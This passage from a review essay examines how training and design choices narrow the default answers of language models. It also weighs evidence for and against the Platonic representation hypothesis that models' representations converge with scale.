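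To test whether the characters were believable, Park and colleagues had 100 people in the United States each watch a replay of one character's life and rank five sets of answers to interview questions. They converted the rankings into ratings, where higher is better.

| Who answered | Rating |
|---|---|
| Full system | 29.89 |
| No reflection | 26.88 |
| No reflection or planning | 25.64 |
| Paid human role-players | 22.95 |
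| No access to memories, reflections or plans | 21.21 |

In Park and colleagues' test, simulated agents were rated more believable than human role-players, and Haghighi and colleagues ask what it means "when a human is a less believable human than a simulated agent". It means less than their question suggests, because the role-players weren't answering as themselves. They were online workers who had watched a replay and then wrote in the character's voice, and Park and colleagues did not present them as the best that people could do. The test also allowed for some mistakes, although Haghighi and colleagues claim otherwise. The full system came first even though Tom, one of its agents, knew what he wanted to discuss at Isabella's party but wasn't sure that there was a party. The test is still based on the assumption that a believable person gives answers that fit their recorded past, as judged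 by American adults.

They conclude that the design makes other ideas of a person "unthinkable". This is too strong, since a programmer could give a whole family one shared memory with fairly small changes to the code. Their more modest warning, that such choices could come to seem natural as software libraries copy them, is more convincing.

### How training could narrow an answer

Haghighi and colleagues suggest that assumptions enter at every stage of development, from the training text to the final product. They studied only finished systems, so they couldn't separate the effects of each stage. Other research provides some evidence about each stage, but not about trees or definitions of a human.

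Pretraining teaches a model what is common in its text. Smallville's dormitory had a bathroom for one person, but characters walked in while someone else was using it. Park and colleagues thought this happened because dormitory bathrooms usually hold several people, and that calling this one a "one-person bathroom" would probably help.

In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, Kwon and Zou (2026) collected 256,000 texts from 16 open models, using openings with no topic, such as "Actually,". OpenAI's GPT-OSS models wrote about programming 27.1% of the time and mathematics 24.6%. Llama models favoured literature (9.1%). Religion made up 4.6% of DeepSeek's output and less than 0.05% of GPT-OSS's. These differences probably reflect the training data, but they don't isolate the effect of pretraining, because the models had also been through later training.

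Preference training comes next. People compare pairs of answers, and developers adjust the model to favour the kind that people choose, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. In the standard theory, the best trade-off between answers $A$ and $B$ is

$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)}=\frac{\pi_0(A)}{\pi_0(B)}\;e^{(r_A-r_B)/\beta}$$

Here $\pi_0$ and $\pi$ are the probabilities before and after training, $r$ is the reward that developers infer from people's choices, and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty. Suppose that 60% of raters prefer a tree without roots and that the original model draws trees with and without roots equally often. The inferred difference in reward is $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, so the odds that the trained model leaves out the roots are $1.5^{1/\beta}$ to 1. With $\beta=1$, the model leaves them out 60% of the time, matching the raters. With $\beta=0.1$, a common setting,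 the odds are about 58 to 1, and the model leaves them out 98% of the time. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) proves that this kind of training can favour majority preferences far beyond their share of the population.

Experiments also suggest that later training can narrow a model's answers. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes experiments by Liu in which training on example answers preserved diversity and preference training reduced it. Afterwards, between 40% and 79% of the questions in the TruthfulQA test got answers that all meant roughly the same thing. Raters may contribute by favouring conventional text. But *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) finds that later training on examples can instead leave answers too varied, depending on the model and the data.

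The finished product adds system instructions and a chat template, the hidden markers that separate the user's words from the model's. Kwon and Zou found that templates made output less varied. When "Let's think step by step" was placed inside a template, models often just asked what the user wanted to think through. When Copilot repeatedly replied that it had no ontology or beliefs, Haghighi and colleagues suspected a built-in rule but could not check.

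### How narrow the defaults are

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) measured repetition across more than 70 models. The researchers gave each model 100 open-ended requests, 50 times each, and scored how similar the answers were in meaning, with 1 as the maximum. For 79% of model-request pairs, the average similarity was above 0.8. Answers from different companies' models were also alike, as some researchers would expect if large models converge. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models compared it to a river.

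In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) repeated the time request with 15 newer models. A river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 answers, which also included many rarer comparisons, such as a pickpocket and a glacier. They also found that 0.8 is a low threshold, since 20% to 32% of pairs passed it even when the two answers to a request expressed different ideas. The original study's pairs passed two to three times as often, so the repetition is real, but less than the original figures suggest.

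Neither study has a human comparison. People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, and they might do so as often as the models do. Haghighi and colleagues also did not count how many people include roots when they draw a tree.

Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of the request, including one that told the model to write as a poet who avoids clichés, on 12 topics. The most effective rewordings reduced the most common idea's share from 48% to about 35% of the answers they could classify, but the number of different ideas did not clearly rise.

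### Knowledge that models don't volunteer

A model's default answer can be a poor guide to what it can produce. GPT-OSS wrote about law less than 0.2% of the time, yet Kwon and Zou note that it isn't necessarily worse than the others on legal tests. Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025), in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, give the example of pumpkins, which are mostly green in Japan. When they asked GPT-4o in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, it answered orange, but it answered green when they asked about pumpkins in Japan.

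Researchers tested seven models on questions with one American answer and one local answer, such as which of two names is more likely "here". A model might get the question in Turkish with no other clue, or in English after the sentence "I live in Turkey". Stating the country usually raised the share of local answers by more than 10 percentage points, and by 68 points for one small model on Bengali questions. This gap averaged 35 points for a small Gemma 2 model and 22 for a larger one. Adding a single local word, such as the name of a dish, removed much of the gap.

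This comparison changes the language as well as the clue, so part of the gap could come from weaker skill in Bengali or Turkish. *The Masked Advantage* (2026) separates the two effects using roughly 80 models and 13 locales. After adjusting for general skill in each language, it finds that asking in the local language nearly always gives better access to local knowledge.

Language can also affect how models describe people, though not consistently. Lu, Song and Zhang (2025), in *Cultural tendencies in generative AI*, found that GPT's answers put more weight on relationships in Chinese and on independence in English. Sun and Wang (2025), in *The fragility of "cultural tendencies" in LLMs*, dispute this. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) tested three models and found that naming the user's country shifted answers towards collectivism by 0.5 to 1.2 standard deviations. Switching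 to the user's language as well made Claude's answers slightly more collectivist and Gemini's slightly more individualist.

These results concern values under the distinction Haghighi and colleagues draw, since someone can put family first and still think of each relative as a separate organism. But the results show that one clause in a prompt can change the picture of a person that a model presents, so the usual picture is probably not the only one the model represents.

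Evidence from inside models supports this. *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (2026) found a feature in a language model that affects how it values connection and self-reliance. When researchers adjusted the feature in one direction, the model wrote that being connected with others matters more, and when they reversed the adjustment, it favoured self-reliance.

Haghighi and colleagues accept that the training data contains alternatives, but say that chatbots rarely offer them unprompted and turn them into caricatures when asked. Veselovsky and colleagues found some support for the second point. Naming a country made a model's stories more alike and more stereotyped. When they instead added a direction to the model's internal activity, the stories became local, stayed as varied as before and were less stereotyped. At least some of the caricature therefore comes from how people ask, rather than from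 a lack of better material in the model.

Haghighi and colleagues did not study users, so their work does not show whether default answers harm anyone. The closest evidence comes from a 2024 writing experiment by Doshi and Hauser, in which help from AI improved the ratings of individual stories but made the stories more similar to one another. That could have happened without any change in what the writers were able to imagine. To test for ontological harm, researchers could ask people to draw a tree or explain what a human is, before and after several months of using a chatbot, and compare them with people who had not used one.

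## The Platonic representation hypothesis: whether design differences disappear with scale

Some assumptions that designers built into AI systems have stopped mattering as models improved. Language models learned what "it" refers to without a hand-written ontology, and AlphaFold 3 handles far more kinds of molecule than AlphaFold 2 without representing amino acids as rigid triangles, as AlphaFold 2 did. If this pattern is general, more data and computing power will eventually correct designers' mistaken assumptions.

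### The bitter lesson

The best-known statement of this view is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) by Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error). Sutton reviewed 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods work best in the long run because computing keeps getting cheaper. Building in researchers' knowledge of a problem helps at first, but progress then levels off, and a method based on large amounts of search or learning overtakes theirs. The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode a human understanding of chess. In speech recognition, statistical models outperformed programs that contained knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract. Sutton advises researchers to stop building in simple accounts of "space, objects, multiple agents, or symmetries" and to build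 in only methods that can discover such things.

But Sutton acknowledges that modern vision networks keep convolution and "certain kinds of invariances", which are assumptions about space and symmetry. Chess programs keep even more assumptions. Their programmers supply the board, the pieces, the legal moves and the definition of winning, without which a search couldn't start. This ontology is exactly right because people invented chess, but nobody can write down a comparable list for a city street. Training AlphaFold 3 on randomly rotated examples only moved the assumption of rotational symmetry from the architecture to the data.

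The history is still good evidence that systems built on detailed human theories of a subject tend to do worse than systems that rely on broad assumptions and computation. Every learner needs some assumptions, though, and we don't yet know whether different broad assumptions all lead to the same representations.

### Five items and two models

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that models' representations converge with scale, despite differences in design. On their view, pictures and text are both projections of one underlying reality, like the shadows on the wall of Plato's cave. As models get better at explaining this data, they come to represent the reality behind it, and so their representations become more alike. A model's architecture, objective or even type of data would then affect how efficiently it learns this shared representation,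 but not which representation it eventually learns.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives three reasons to expect models' representations to become more alike with scale. Few representations work well for many tasks at once, so training on more tasks leaves fewer options. Larger models are more likely to find the best representation if there is one. Neural networks also tend toward simple solutions, which narrows the options further.

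To compare two models, Huh and colleagues give both the same $n$ items and find the $k$ nearest neighbours of each item in each model's internal activity. If $S_A(i)$ and $S_B(i)$ are the neighbours of item $i$ in models $A$ and $B$, the similarity of the models is the average share of neighbours they have in common:

$$m=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|S_A(i)\cap S_B(i)|}{k}$$

Suppose that a vision model receives five photographs and a language model receives their captions, and that each model places the items along a line. The vision model goes by appearance and puts the lemon at 1, the tennis ball at 2, the orange at 4, the basketball at 5 and the racket at 9. The language model goes by use and puts the lemon at 1, the orange at 2, the basketball at 6, the tennis ball at 8 and the racket at 9. With $k=2$, the neighbours are:

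| Item | Vision model | Language model | Share in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lemon | tennis ball, orange | orange, basketball | 1/2 |
| Tennis ball | lemon, orange | racket, basketball | 0 |
| Orange | basketball, tennis ball | lemon, basketball | 1/2 |
| Basketball | orange, tennis ball | tennis ball, racket | 1/2 |
| Racket | basketball, orange | tennis ball, basketball | 1/2 |

The similarity of 0.4 is below chance, because two models with randomly chosen neighbours would share $k/(n-1)=2/4=0.5$ of them on average. With 1,024 items and $k=10$, chance is only about 0.01.

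### How alike the models were

Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models on 1,000 photographs of places, using each photograph's 10 nearest neighbours in each model. Models that did well on more of 19 standard vision tasks also shared more neighbours with one another. This is weaker evidence about design than the number of models suggests, because 60 of them were ResNets, a family of convolutional networks, trained with contrastive objectives. These 60 differed mainly in their training pictures, some of which were synthetic, so the weaker models may have shared fewer neighbours because they were trained on unusual pictures.

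The more surprising result comes from comparing vision models with language models trained only on text. Huh and colleagues did this using 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours matched those of the vision models. The highest similarity was 0.16 out of a possible 1, so even the best pair shared fewer than two neighbours in ten. That is about 16 times what chance would produce. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 is noise or a real difference.

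"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" first tried centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the similarities between all pairs of items, and found only a very weak trend. It preferred nearest neighbours partly because it may not matter exactly how similar a model considers an orange and Bill Gates. That reason is sensible, but using nearest neighbours narrows the claim to items that are close together.

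"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" reports that training on a label set changed how well a vision model matched language models. CLIP, which learned from pictures with captions, matched them better than the other vision models did, but it matched them less well after further training on ImageNet's categories.

### A proof for an idealized world

Huh and colleagues also give a mathematical argument. Imagine that the world is a sequence of discrete events, and that a model learns to tell pairs of observations that occur close together from pairs drawn at random. Under mild conditions, the best representation $f$ for this task satisfies

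$$\langle f(a),f(b)\rangle=\log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}+c$$

The left side measures how similar the representations of $a$ and $b$ are, and $c$ is a constant. Suppose that rain and umbrellas each occur in 10% of moments and occur together in 4%. If they were unrelated, they would occur together in 1% of moments, so the logarithm is $\log 4\approx1.39$. If every event has exactly one picture and one description, pictures and descriptions have the same frequencies as the events, and the logarithm is 1.39 for both models.

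Real observations don't meet this condition. Touch conveys shape but not colour, and no photograph can convey the idea "I believe in the freedom of speech". Huh and colleagues accept this and suggest that the information two kinds of data share would limit how alike models trained on them can become. Images and text also record the same facts at different rates. A colour photograph shows the colour of every banana in it, while writers seldom mention the colour unless the banana is green.

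The proof also starts from a world already divided into discrete events. Brian Cantwell Smith would have called this starting from the map. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that different models' representations align but rejects the Platonic explanation, partly because a sequence of events isn't a representation that models could converge to. Huh and colleagues could answer that the models converge on the events' statistics, but those statistics still depend on someone deciding what counts as an event.

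Two models could agree perfectly and still differ in part of their ontology. If one described dots by size and brightness and the other used rotated mixtures of those properties, each dot would have the same neighbours in both, and the models would score 1.

Huh and colleagues also limit the hypothesis to models that must do many things well. They say narrow systems, such as a program that predicts protein structures or a car that follows lanes, might not converge. The orbit transformer, which did not use Newton's law to generalize despite its large training set, is another narrow system.

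### Corrected scores

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that larger models can seem more alike for reasons unrelated to what they have learned. Similarity measures such as CKA give two sets of random numbers a higher score when each item is represented by more numbers. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. For models with 24 and 32 layers, that is 768 comparisons, any of which could score high by chance.

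To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures, and repeated the whole comparison many times. They took a score $\tau$ that shuffled data rarely exceeds, usually the top 5%, as the new zero:

$$s_{\text{corrected}}=\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right)$$

After this correction, the correlation between a language model's ability and its CKA similarity to vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45. When similarity was measured by nearest neighbours instead, the correlation stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models converge on which items are close to each other, but not on the distances between them.

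Shi, Han and colleagues showed in *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) that the correction can remove a real trend. The chance level for CKA is highest in layers whose activity varies in many independent directions, which are not necessarily the layers where two models match best. For the original LLaMA models, correcting the best match turned a trend of 0.68 into one of −0.85. When Shi and colleagues compared fixed layers instead, the corrected trend kept its direction. It is therefore unsettled whether models converge on overall distances.

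### Larger samples

The nearest-neighbour result has a different weakness. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) shows that it depends on how many items are compared. Among 1,024 items, the ten nearest neighbours of a photograph of a car may include anything with wheels. Among millions, the nearest neighbours are cars in the same pose for a vision model, but captions about the same make for a language model. For one pair of models, the similarity fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million.

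Shi and colleagues point out that part of this fall comes from the change of scale. Ten neighbours are the closest 1% of 1,024 items but less than a millionth of the larger set. When Koepke and colleagues used the closest 1% at every set size, the similarity stayed stable. But scale can't explain the whole fall, because pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger sets. A score of 0.008 is about 12,000 times chance, which suggests some similarity, but two models with the same representation would agree at every level of detail.

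Koepke and colleagues conclude that vision and language models share broad categories but arrange the details differently. Their results support the hypothesis slightly more than this conclusion suggests. Within single ImageNet categories, agreement between vision and language models about which pictures were most alike was 77 to 85% as high as agreement among vision models. Longer captions increased agreement, but only up to 100 to 250 words, so missing detail in the captions doesn't explain the whole gap.

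They also tested 55 language models to see whether the trend had continued. It partly continued when they measured ability by text prediction and common sense, but newer models improved on tests of reasoning and knowledge without becoming more like the vision models. The vision models in this test were all versions of DINOv2, which could explain the limit.

### Molecules and galaxies

Scientific data offer a cleaner test because measurements can show whether models agree on something true. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang et al., 2025) compared 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins. Some received chemical formulas written as text and others the 3D positions of atoms, yet their representations were clearly related. Models that predicted the energy of materials more accurately had representations more similar to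 those of the best model.

This is probably the best evidence for the hypothesis outside pictures and text, but models can also be alike because they all miss the same differences. In the same study, nearly all the models collapsed onto a representation with little information in it when given molecules very different from the training data. By measures of overall distance, they agreed more on these unfamiliar molecules than on familiar materials. Training data also seemed to matter more than architecture. MACE and a model with a nearly identical design had very different representations when one had learned from small molecules and the other from materials.

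*Shared Geometry Is Not Shared Physics* (Duraphe, Kannappan and colleagues, 2026) tested 36 models on galaxies that different telescopes had observed. In all 139 comparisons, the models grouped the same galaxies together more often than chance, whichever telescope the data came from. Larger models were no better at this than smaller ones.

Duraphe and colleagues then trained linear probes to read a galaxy's redshift, the stretching of its light that indicates its distance. The probes worked moderately well on new galaxies from the same telescope, with an average $R^2$ of 0.503. On another telescope's images of the same galaxies, every probe did worse than always guessing the average, with a median $R^2$ of −1.43. This is a strict test, because a probe would fail even if the second telescope only shifted all of a model's activity by a constant amount, which would leave every neighbour the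 same. Even so, a scientist who reused the probe because the neighbours matched would get badly wrong distances.

### Where the agreement comes from

If models do grow more alike, it might be because they have found the structure of the world, but it might also be because they learned from the same websites or human categories, or have nearly the same architecture. Huh and colleagues raise part of this concern, noting that researchers often try to imitate human reasoning and favour designs that suit the available hardware.

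In *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) tested two of these explanations. They trained pairs of small models and varied how many training examples each pair shared. Sharing more examples generally made the models more similar, even on types of data that neither was trained on.

Li and colleagues also made a set of pictures that each combined a shape, a digit and a colour. Both models in a pair learned from identical pictures, but one might learn to name the shape and the other the digit. The models in such pairs were less alike than those whose labels overlapped, and models that both learned all three properties were the most alike. This is direct evidence that a label set shapes a representation when the pictures and architecture stay the same. The size of the effect is uncertain, because the number of categories also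 rose, from about 10 to 800, and a finer set of labels could by itself raise the CKA score they used.

Evidence also suggests that architecture affects how similar models' representations are. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that language models with random, untrained weights were more similar to one another than trained ones. The untrained models had learned nothing about the world, so their similarity had to come from their design and the inputs. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) reports that architecture predicted CKA similarity better than the developer or the data source. However, it compared only four models, and their nearest neighbours did not show the same division by architecture.

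When two models agree on something false, the world can't explain the agreement, but shared errors in test results are harder to interpret. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often choose the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models do so more often. But if an answer key is wrong, as many ImageNet labels are, good models will be marked wrong together for giving the right answer. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because three sensible forecasters who each give an event a 30% chance will all be wrong by the same amount if it happens, even if they have read nothing in common.

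### An observation that would decide

To separate these explanations, researchers would have to vary the world and the human record of it independently. They could train one group of models on recordings from cameras and radar that nobody had aimed at anything in particular, and a second group, with different architectures, on text. If the two groups' representations grew more alike as the models improved, shared examples and photographers' habits could not be the reason.

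A second test could use text with a systematic mistake. Suppose every book in a collection calls whales fish but also mentions that they breathe air and suckle their young. If models converge because of how the world is structured, those trained on these books should place whales closer to cows as they improve, as models trained on anatomical measurements would. If they converge because of human categories, they should keep placing whales near fish.

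*Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (Park, 2026) came closest to the first test. Park trained networks on data from seven geometric tasks in an artificial world of 5,075 cities with known coordinates. Networks trained on different single tasks arranged the cities differently, but networks trained on several tasks each arranged them similarly, even when they had no task in common. Shared internet text can't explain this result, which supports the idea that fewer representations will work when a network has many tasks. But Park had already reduced the world to points with coordinates, and every task concerned geometry. The experiment shows that networks can converge on an ontology that their designer built into all of their data, but it doesn't test whether they would converge without one.

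No study appears to have made the observation that would settle this question in large models. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026), which argues for a shared reality, points out that vision and language models have few training examples in common, but it calls separating shared data from shared world structure "an open question". The small overlap only partly answers that question, because people chose both what to photograph and what to write about.
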